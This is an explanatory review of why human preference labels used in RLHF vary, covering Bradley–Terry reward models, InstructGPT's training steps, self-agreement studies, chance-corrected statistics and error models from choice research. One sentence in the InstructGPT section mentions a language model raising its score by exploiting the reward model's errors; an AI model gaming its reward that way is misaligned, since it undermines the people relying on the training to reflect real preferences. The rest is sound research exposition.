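# Whether inconsistent human labels reflect noise, indifference or hidden heterogeneity

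## What does it mean for a labeler to be inconsistent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of AI outputs. The people who make these judgments, called labelers, read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these picks, use them to fit a model that gives responses a numerical score called the reward, and then train the AI system to write responses that score highly. The method suits tasks with no answer key. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, contrasts a math answer, which is right or wrong, with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which can only be compared by asking which one people like better.

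A labeler who sees the same pair of responses again may pick the other one, and two labelers who see the same pair often disagree. Anyone who fits a single reward to these answers has to assume something about why they vary. The labelers may have made random mistakes, they may have had no preference and picked a response because the form required it, or the data may mix several real but conflicting preferences.

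### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form. Contractors watched pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each clip a second or two long, and indicated which showed the better behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to produce InstructGPT.

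Their procedure had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response in any pair a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. A penalty for diverging from the imitation-trained model limited how much the language model could raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

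The middle step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and their difference is the reward gap. When the gap is zero, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, derives the formula above by giving every response a positive strength. The chance of picking A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and each strength is e raised to the power of the response's reward.

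To fit the rewards, developers look for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. That comes to the same thing as minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the two rewards to reduce it.

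The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant c to both changes nothing, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Rewards of 3 and 1 therefore predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101, and no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards before the reinforcement learning step so that the labelers' own example answers had an average reward of zero.

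The same formula also assumes that human error depends on how close the options are, so close pairs should draw mixed answers and lopsided pairs nearly unanimous ones. Christiano and colleagues doubted the second part because they thought people have some constant chance of making a mistake, however obvious the choice is. They changed the formula to allow a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random. Lambert describes Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation and "not a law of nature," and this change is a fair example of why.

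### Reversals, disagreements and cycles

People who work with labels use "inconsistent" for at least three different events, any of which can happen without the others.

One kind of inconsistency is a reversal, in which a single labeler gives different answers to the same question asked twice. Self-agreement is the rate at which a labeler gives the same answer both times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checker who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on the next. Finding reversals requires repeating questions and recording who answered them. Most RLHF data collection does neither for this purpose, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output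 again.

Disagreement between two labelers is different from one labeler changing an answer. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for the task, but this inter-labeler agreement rate doesn't measure how often labelers reverse their own answers. Chew and colleagues imagine two people judging twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One has the medical background to know that it can and answers "true" both times, while the other answers "false" both times, so they disagree each time even though neither changes an answer.

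A cycle needs at least three options, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other colors tie. Box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle. A labeler comparing responses on accuracy, tone and length could easily choose in the same way.

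An RLHF reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, in which a labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Rankings can also hide cycles. When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine responses, the ranking produced 36 pairwise comparisons that could not contain a cycle, even if the labeler would have produced one when asked about each pair separately.

### Noise, indifference and heterogeneity

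A reversal, a disagreement or a cycle is a pattern in the recorded answers and doesn't by itself show what caused it. Noise, indifference and hidden heterogeneity are competing explanations.

On the noise reading, each labeler has a fixed preference and sometimes misreports it. Chew and colleagues borrow an example from survey research: someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours in one interview and four in the next, because of bad recall or distraction. A labeler who prefers response A but skims the page and clicks B makes a similar mistake. If these mistakes are independent, and each labeler is right more often than wrong, then pooling enough answers will recover the underlying preference. Chew and colleagues remark that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement this way. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a decade of work in language processing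 which argues that ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and differing values also produce disagreement.

Indifference means holding two options to be equally good. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two completions with very similar content. A user who likes them equally can say so only if the screen has a button for it. On a forced choice, which offers only A or B, that user has to click one, and the dataset records the click like any other preference. Some projects use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and the developers then reduced the graded answers to A or B for training.

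People who are not indifferent can click just as arbitrarily if they have no opinion on the question at all. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues found a labeler who scored the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the system offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to think of an opinion about a greeting that would change that much. But the researchers inferred from the content that the labeler had no preference to report, and someone moving the slider carelessly could have given the same scores.

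Two options are incomparable for a labeler who has considered both, ranks neither above the other, and does not regard them as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. One way to distinguish incomparability from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If the two are equal in value, a small but noticeable improvement to one should make it better than the other. But if a labeler is torn between a blunt, accurate reply to a grieving person and a gentle, vague one, tidying a clumsy sentence in the blunt reply probably won't decide it. Labelers can sometimes resolve such cases with a little more work, such as running the two programs they are comparing, though some cases may never be resolved.

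Christiano and colleagues' 2017 interface recorded part of this distinction. Contractors could mark two clips as equally good, which the researchers counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A forced choice records all of these states as a vote for A or B.

The third reading, heterogeneity, means that one dataset contains several real preferences. In the simplest case, the preferences differ between people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Neither user has made a mistake, and both would probably judge it the same way next week.

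One person can also hold more than one preference, depending on context or state of mind. A labeler in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored a neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers' explanation is that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, and that a different impression was stronger each time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explores the related idea that working conditions may change a labeler's state during annotation and systematically distort the labels.

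It is unclear whether inconsistency caused by a labeler's temporary state counts as noise, because Chew and colleagues class fatigue and distraction as sources of error. A workable test is whether the state changed what the labeler wanted or only how well they reported it. A tired labeler who misreads a response has made an error, but one who wants shorter answers while tired has a temporarily different preference, which might well match a tired user's.

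Steady disagreement can also arise when labelers are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. They don't consider this a difference in preferences and would rather fix the question. In a table of labels, though, it looks exactly like two groups with different tastes, and each labeler may be consistent from one day to the next.

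### Sixty labels out of a hundred

Suppose a dataset holds 100 forced-choice labels on a single pair of responses. Each comes from a different person, and there is no record of who gave which. Sixty favor A and forty favor B. At least three quite different crowds could have produced this:

(i) All 100 labelers are alike, and each picks A with probability 0.6.

(ii) Twenty labelers firmly prefer A, and the other 80 toss a coin. About 40 of those 80 choose A, so A gets about 60 votes.

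(iii) Sixty labelers firmly prefer A, and forty firmly prefer B.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result for all three crowds, even though their votes split the same way for different reasons. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of picking A equals the observed share, 0.6, which means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Nobody in the dataset reported how strongly they felt, so the size of the gap depends only on how the votes split.

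*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of the puzzle. In its model, a labeler's underlying response is a preference for one option, a preference for the other, or neither, where "neither" includes ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparability. When the interface forces a choice, a fair coin decides the "neither" cases. Anonymous labels then determine the overall lean toward A, but not how much lasting disagreement there is between labelers or how many of the votes were coin tosses. A million more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 60 percent more precise, so telling the crowds apart requires a different kind of data.

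Real crowds will be mixtures of these cases, and even a pure case can have more than one explanation. The identical labelers in (i) might all prefer A and make mistakes 40 percent of the time, though that would be a remarkably high error rate. Or each might have a preference that changes with context and favors A in six contexts out of ten. Ghafouri and colleagues are willing to call such a lean a weak preference, and they think training on it can be defensible. The 80 labelers in (ii) who choose at random could be indifferent, torn, or without an opinion.

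How a developer should act on the labels depends on which reading is right. If the identical labelers all prefer A and sometimes slip, then A is the better response for everybody and the forty votes for B are errors to average away. With the coin-tossers, only twenty people prefer A. If the other eighty are truly indifferent, they lose nothing by getting A, and their labels should be recorded as ties. With two firm camps, giving everyone A leaves forty people with the response they like less, so a developer has reason to keep the groups apart and perhaps to give each its own answer. Saravanan and colleagues pair similar actions with their own version of the three cases, but they warn that lasting disagreement need not reflect a difference in values. If the forty who chose B had taken "helpful" to mean something else, a clearer instruction would do more good than a second reward model.

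## How often do people reverse their own judgments?

Self-agreement is the rate at which labelers repeat their own earlier answers. It shows how much inconsistency arises within individuals, but doesn't explain why people change their minds. Very few studies have measured it for AI responses, and all of them are small. Research on text labeling has produced more measurements, and decision researchers have asked subjects the same questions more than once for decades.

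### Repeated judgments of AI responses

The closest match to an ordinary RLHF comparison comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, they saw two responses by the same model, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

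Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). The rate was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) when they had first called it "slightly better." Agreement depended only on which response they preferred, so a change from "much better" to "slightly better" still counted as agreement, but a change to "about the same" did not. The 24 disagreements may therefore include changes to a tie as well as reversals.

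The pairs were not near-duplicates, because the researchers had kept only the 15 of each person's 100 candidates in which personal details changed the response most. The participants were also judging answers to questions they had really asked, so one would expect them to have stronger opinions than a contractor reading a stranger's query.

With only seventy-five comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate is roughly 57 to 79 percent if we treat them as independent. The true uncertainty is greater because they came from only ten people. Weak preferences plausibly flip more often than strong ones, but the 15-point difference between them could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −7 to 37 points. The researchers still relied on this difference and tested their reward model only on "much better" comparisons. The model correctly predicted 72.8 percent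 of those, close to the rate at which people repeated their own judgments on them. A model's accuracy could exceed that rate, because a slip in either of two answers can cause a reversal, while a prediction has to match only one answer.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports higher self-agreement. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored answers from ChatInvent, an AI assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses. They rated each answer on four qualities, choosing from three labels for each, such as "not complete," "partially complete" and "complete." Five of the 35 questions were duplicates, and on those they repeated their own label 82 percent of the time. Their job was easier than most labelers' in one respect, because the screen always showed the scoring rules and notes on what the answer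 should contain.

There is little other evidence beyond these two studies and some repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed. Collecting more would not be hard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes repeating some comparisons in each labeler's queue and using how often their answers match to judge the quality of their work.

### Correcting for chance

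The 82 percent and the 68 percent aren't directly comparable, because people can match their own earlier answers by chance, and this is more likely in some tasks than in others. Suppose a content moderator labels 100 comments as harmless or harmful, then labels them again a month later. Each time, the moderator calls a random 90 of them harmless without reading any. On average, 81 comments will be called harmless twice (0.9 × 0.9) and one will be called harmful twice (0.1 × 0.1), so self-agreement is 82 percent, the same as the chemists'. Someone who chose between response A and response B by tossing a coin would match their earlier choices only 50 percent of the time.

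Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The moderator's kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18, or zero. A labeler who picks A and B equally often and repeats 82 choices out of 100 gets (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1. The chemists were clearly not guessing, since their kappa was 0.69. Theirs was a weighted kappa, which counts "partially complete" against "complete" as a smaller mismatch than "not complete" against "complete."

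Another common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It works for any number of labelers and can give partial credit for near misses. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but the two statistics can have different values on the same data.

Chance-corrected measures such as kappa aren't always better than a percentage, because they depend on how often people use each answer. A careful moderator can get a low kappa merely because almost every comment in the batch is harmless. A percentage is easier to interpret when there are two options and people use them about equally, as is roughly the case when they must choose between two shuffled responses.

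### Repeated labels on text

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 14 university students to compare pairs of German-to-English machine translations of TED talks, with the option of stating no preference. Of the 400 pairs, 100 appeared twice, always in different batches. The students' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged an alpha of 0.51. For 16 participants who scored single translations from 1 to 5, self-agreement was 0.40, though a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small.

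The students also varied considerably in how consistent they were. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent students, the alpha between students rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Generally unreliable students therefore probably caused some of the original disagreement, but most of it remained among the most consistent five.

The main source on text labeling more broadly is *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers did four tasks of 50 items each: spotting offensive language, judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. After two weeks they labeled everything again, and the 16 who finished both rounds of all four tasks gave the same answer 74.2 percent of the time.

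The rate ranged from 69.2 percent for positive and negative sentiment to 80.5 percent for reference. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected labels on the two social tasks, offense and sentiment, to be more stable because they thought people hold settled views about such things, but the results didn't show that split. Everyone reversed some of their answers, not just a few careless workers. The least consistent person repeated 67.5 percent of their answers and the most consistent 81.5 percent, so nobody came close to the perfect stability that most dataset builders assume.

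These numbers are probably worse than ordinary labeling would produce, because the researchers deliberately picked items on which the original labelers had disagreed. Individuals are also likely to waver on such items, and a random sample of text would contain more easy cases.

The same team searched the main archive of language processing research, which held more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported self-agreement. That is very few, even though many of the 80,000 involve no human labels. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeat labels usually cited quality control, and none raised the possibility that a changed answer might carry information. By contrast, physiotherapists and speech pathologists often report self-agreement.

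An earlier experiment on hate speech gave nearly the same result. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later, with half of the texts translated into the other language. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.49. Self-agreement was slightly higher for the translated texts than for those repeated in the same language.

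Individuals' self-agreement here ranged from 20.0 to 91.6 percent. Twenty percent is far below what coin tossing would produce on a two-way question, so that person was doing something systematic, perhaps mixing up the two labels in one of the rounds. The group's majority label was generally steadier than individual labels, staying the same for 88.4 percent of the texts. Pooling would have that effect if individual reversals were mostly independent of one another.

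Self-agreement was lower on a more complicated task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 persuasion techniques appeared. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. Together, the repeated sets covered 150 dialogues. Average self-agreement was an alpha of 0.442, with partial credit when two sets of techniques overlapped. It was 0.514 among the psychologists and communication experts, and 0.394 among the teachers, parents and adolescents.

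On average, annotators kept a label in the second round 65 percent of the time, but some techniques were much harder to label consistently than others. Annotators kept "door-in-the-face," in which someone makes an outrageous request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, 75 percent of the time, but they kept the vaguer "liking" only 40.8 percent of the time.

### Repeated choices outside labeling

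Economists have found that people also reverse choices that require little reading or interpretation, such as whether to take $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100. Camerer (1989), Hey and Orme (1994) and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) each gave people the same choices between gambles more than once, and in each case people often switched. A gamble states its payoffs and probabilities in full, so it is hard to blame the switching on an unclear instruction or two readings of a word like "helpful."

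Experts also change their minds about cases in their own field. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "occasion noise" for variation in one person's judgments of the same case from one occasion to another. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite the book for evidence that judgments shift with mood, the time of day, the weather and the recent results of a favorite sports team. Noise in this sense includes more than random misreporting, since a mood can also change what a person wants.

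### How long to wait before asking again

A second answer is useful only if it is a fresh judgment. If people are asked again after ten minutes, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If they are asked again after a year, they may have learned something or changed their views, so two different answers can both be accurate reports.

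Most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed repeated items within a single session, which risks the memory problem. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out the gap between repeats. Two varied the gap on purpose. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared gaps from a few minutes to a few days and found more inconsistency at longer ones. Li and colleagues (2010) tried gaps of one week, two weeks and a month on a task of matching words between translations, and consistency fell steadily as the gap grew.

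Either fading memory or changing views could produce that decline. The hate speech experiment helps a little in telling them apart, because its participants came back at different times. There was no sign of a further drop beyond the two-week minimum, though there were few data points. If that holds up, two weeks is long enough for people to forget their answers, and slow changes of opinion don't add much over the following month or so. By the same reasoning, the three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was somewhat short, and its 68 percent may be slightly too high. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes letting employers tie pay to how often labelers match their earlier answers, which could make the problem worse by giving labelers a reason to remember them.

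In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two people scored 250 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), then scored them again four months later. The correlation between their first and second scores was 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other. Both recognized some of the texts, but neither could recall their earlier scores. One of them suspected that the order of the texts affected the scores, because a text might seem more objective after several subjective ones.

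The two labelers agreed better with each other in the second round, with a correlation of 0.68, than either did with their own earlier scores. But 220 of the 250 texts were in the set because one labeler's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the others. Selecting texts that way picks up many of the first round's worst slips, and slips tend not to repeat. Agreement would therefore have improved even if nobody understood the task any better, so the improvement doesn't show that the two had converged on the right answer.

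Learning may well explain some of the changed labels in the persuasion study. Before participants relabeled their first 30 dialogues, they had labeled 175 others and attended a session that cleared up technical misunderstandings. They often replaced the vague "liking" with the more specific "labeling." A language model also predicted the labels on the main set slightly better when its examples were 30 of the later labels rather than the early ones, with overlap scores of 0.536 and 0.521 against the human answers. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any improvement. Their evidence for improvement is modest, but at least some of the changed labels look like corrections.

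Time and practice don't fully explain why people reverse their judgments. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return." The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the low agreement. This is only one person, but the contrast suggests that over the same interval, people can be fairly consistent on one part of a task and much less consistent on another.

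### Agreement between labelers

Several of these studies also measured how often different labelers agreed, which gives self-agreement something to be compared with.

| Study | Material | People | Gap | Self-agreement | Inter-labeler agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granqvist and colleagues | Scores for AI answers | 5 | Not stated | Weighted kappa 0.69 | Weighted kappa 0.59 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Pairs of translations | 14 | Separate batches | Alpha 0.51 | Alpha 0.24 |
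| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four text tasks | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hate speech | 22 | 2–8 weeks | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Persuasion techniques | 25 | 2–4 weeks | Alpha 0.442 | Alpha 0.319 |

In every row, people agree with themselves more than with one another. If all labelers shared the same preferences and made independent random errors at the same rate, two answers from one person would match no more often than answers from two people. So something specific to each person must carry over from one round to the next. It could be a lasting difference in taste or in how people read the question, or, where the rounds were close together, memory of the earlier answer.

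RLHF projects have mostly reported only the last column. The figures from before 2025 are out of date because the responses people compare have changed so much, but they show what developers were used to. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time when picking the best of four texts. Chance agreement with four options is only about 25 percent, so the corrected figure is about 0.47, nearly the same as the 0.46 for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed 73 percent of the time on a two-way choice. The researchers agreed with their hired labelers far less, on 38 percent of comparisons in one task and 46 percent in another.

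*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 73 percent of the time on average, excluding comparisons where someone had expressed indifference. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, to about 80 percent on the easiest. It rose to about 95 percent when the researchers discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to give up a real difference of opinion, so the 95 percent doesn't prove that the earlier disagreements were mistakes.

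Careful raters can still have low agreement. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), raters comparing translations gave the same answer only 45 to 55 percent of the time, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. They were paying attention, since they missed only 1 of 40 spam items planted among whole documents and 5 of 128 among single sentences. But the translations were good enough to be hard to tell apart, and nobody had told the raters how to weigh one kind of error against another.

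In two projects that let people declare a tie, much of the disagreement was between a tie and a winner. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5 percent. In nearly all the other mismatches, one group chose a winner and the other declared a tie.

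The most recent figures, from November 2026, are similar. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers. After the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest, the other five had an alpha of 0.47, no better than the chance-corrected figures from 2019 and 2022. But in 63 percent of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. If the annotators had been forced to choose, and those who saw a tie had clicked at random, about half of those ties would have entered the dataset as disagreements over which response was better.

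## When is a reversal just random error?

A labeler who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may have preferred A all along and made a mistake on Thursday. RLHF methods usually assume that such reversals are noise, whereas Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, describes models of choice error as hypotheses, which researchers can often test. The pattern a test should look for depends on how the mistakes arise.

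### Constant slips and close calls

The simplest assumption is that a fixed share of answers is wrong, whatever the question. Camerer and Harless (1994) used it in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* to compare theories of how people choose between gambles. Economists call this assumption the "tremble" model. The name suggests that people always decide correctly but sometimes hit the wrong button. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) thinks "trembling brain" is a better metaphor, because people can also misread an option, forget one while judging the other, or misremember what they decided.

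The main alternative is that errors become more common as the options get closer in value. The psychologists Gustav Fechner and Louis Thurstone developed this idea from experiments on perception, long before anyone applied it to gambles or chatbots. Birnbaum gives the example of two gold coins that weigh 100 and 105 grams. Someone who lifts each coin once has about a 20 percent chance of judging the lighter one to be heavier, but nobody would make that mistake if the heavier coin weighed 500 grams.

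Hey and Orme (1994) modeled choices between gambles as a true preference plus random error, and the Bradley–Terry model can be read the same way. The labeler perceives the true reward gap between A and B plus a random error, and picks A whenever the total is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of picking A is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

The two kinds of model predict very different reversal rates. The table gives the chance that a labeler who judges the same pair twice, independently, will give different answers. The last column gives the rate under the compromise Christiano and colleagues adopted, which adds some random answers to the Bradley–Terry model.

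| Reward gap | Tremble with 10% errors | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 47% | 48% |
| 1 | 18% | 39% | 41% |
| 2 | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| 4 | 18% | 4% | 12% |

The tremble model predicts as many reversals on easy pairs as on hard ones, while Bradley–Terry predicts almost none once the gap between the options is large enough. In a model that combines the two, the reversal rate never falls below 9.5 percent, because half of the random answers are wrong even when the choice is obvious.

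Data that Birnbaum reanalyzed are strong evidence against a constant error rate. In the experiment, 327 people judged all ten possible pairs of five gambles twice, choosing one gamble from each pair. The gambles formed a series in which the prize rose as the chance of winning fell. People reversed 20 to 22 percent of their choices for neighbors in the series, which were the most alike, and 7 to 17 percent for the other pairs.

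Birnbaum also divided the participants into 183 who had reversed at most one of their ten choices and 144 who had reversed more. Both groups found the same pairs difficult, with a correlation of 0.89 between their error rates across the ten pairs. The way they were divided doesn't explain this agreement, because it guarantees only that one group will have more errors.

The closeness of the options can't explain every error. Birnbaum notes that some people choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative, and no theory holds that they truly prefer it. The evidence from gambles therefore best fits a mix of a few slips on any question and errors that become more common as the options get closer.

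The evidence is thinner for AI responses. In the retests from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, weak preferences changed more often than strong ones, though the difference may be due to chance. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare AI responses on a screen that blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They agreed less on pairs that they took longer to read and moved around more before deciding. These pairs may have been harder and so caused more errors, or people's tastes may have differed on them. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody judged a pair twice.

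### Estimating the error rate from two answers

Researchers don't have to settle how errors depend on the gap if they can measure each question's error rate separately. The true-and-error model does this using two answers from the same person to the same question. It assumes that the person's true preference stays fixed between the answers, that each answer has the same chance of being wrong, and that errors in the two answers are independent.

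Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives the equations for one question asked twice. Let p be the share of labelers who truly prefer A, and let e be the error rate, which must be below one half. The four possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

P(A, then A) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(A, then B) = p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

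P(B, then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B, then B) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

A labeler can answer A twice by preferring A and making no errors, or by preferring B and making two. A labeler who reverses has made exactly one error, and the chance of that is the same whichever response they prefer. The chance of a reversal is therefore 2e(1 − e), where e is the chance of an error on each answer. As Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, it doesn't depend on p, the probability that a labeler prefers A.

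Suppose 100 labelers judge a pair twice. Forty-six choose A both times, 22 choose B both times, 16 switch from A to B, and 16 switch from B to A. The reversal rate is 32 percent, and solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 gives e = 0.2. (The equation has another solution, 0.8, but the model rules out error rates above one half.)

On each occasion, 62 of the 100 labelers choose A. This group should consist of the people who prefer A and answer correctly, plus those who prefer B and make an error. If p is the share who prefer A, then 0.62 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Random errors have made a 70–30 split in preferences look like 62–38.

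The four counts must add up to 100, so only three of them are free to vary. Estimating p and e uses up two, which leaves one degree of freedom to test the model. The test is whether switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A. Birnbaum gives a hypothetical case in which 32 people switch one way and 12 the other, and the model fails. An imbalance like that suggests that something changed between the two rounds. The annotators in the persuasion study who often replaced "liking" with "labeling," but presumably not the reverse, would probably produce such an imbalance.

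The answers of the 327 people choosing between gambles passed the test on all ten pairs, with estimated error rates between 4 and 13 percent. A rival model, which treats every answer as an independent random draw with the same probabilities for everyone, failed on all ten. For one pair it predicted that about 143 people would choose the safer gamble both times, but 181 did. Something clearly carried over from people's first answers to their second, most likely their preferences.

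An estimated error rate also shows how many strange answers to expect by accident. Birnbaum imagines an 18 percent reversal rate on a choice between two gambles, one of which pays more whatever happens. That implies an error rate of 10 percent, so if a tenth of the answers favor the worse gamble, error alone could explain them.

### Applying the model to labels

The German hate speech study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran suits this calculation because its participants had only two labels to choose from. They reversed 25.5 percent of their labels. Random error alone would explain this if about 15 percent of labels, or one in seven, were wrong. That is a reasonable estimate of the error rate required, though it averages over people and texts with very different rates.

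*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68 percent self-agreement, which implies an error rate (e) of at most 0.2 under the true-and-error model. The rate would be exactly 0.2 if all 24 mismatches were reversals. But some may be changes from a preference to a tie, which the model's equations for two options don't cover. If half of the mismatches were ties, only 12 of the other 63 comparisons were reversals, and the error rate would be about 0.11. If all 24 were ties, there were no reversals.

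### Errors and changes of mind

A 32 percent reversal rate implies a 20 percent error rate only if nobody's true preference changed. The same reversal rate would result if labelers made errors 10 percent of the time and about 22 percent of them changed their minds between rounds. The model would still pass its test as long as equal numbers changed in each direction.

Birnbaum describes experiments with Bahra in which a few people reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of questions and another. Under the true-and-error model, the chance that random error reverses any one choice is at most one half, so the chance that independent errors reverse all 20 is at most about one in a million. Something systematic must have caused these reversals, and Birnbaum's explanation is that the people's true preferences had changed.

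Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defend a different view, that preferences themselves are probabilistic. Someone may be unsure what they prefer on a given occasion, and each answer is a new draw from the possibilities. To check whether repeated answers behaved like independent draws with fixed odds, they analyzed an experiment in which 18 people judged the same pairs of gambles 20 times each. Only about 3 percent of their 540 tests rejected independence, no more than expected by chance. Birnbaum had found that answers in part of these data were more alike when people gave them closer together in time, as they would be if preferences drifted. Cha and colleagues replied that this result did not hold in the other two-thirds of the data.

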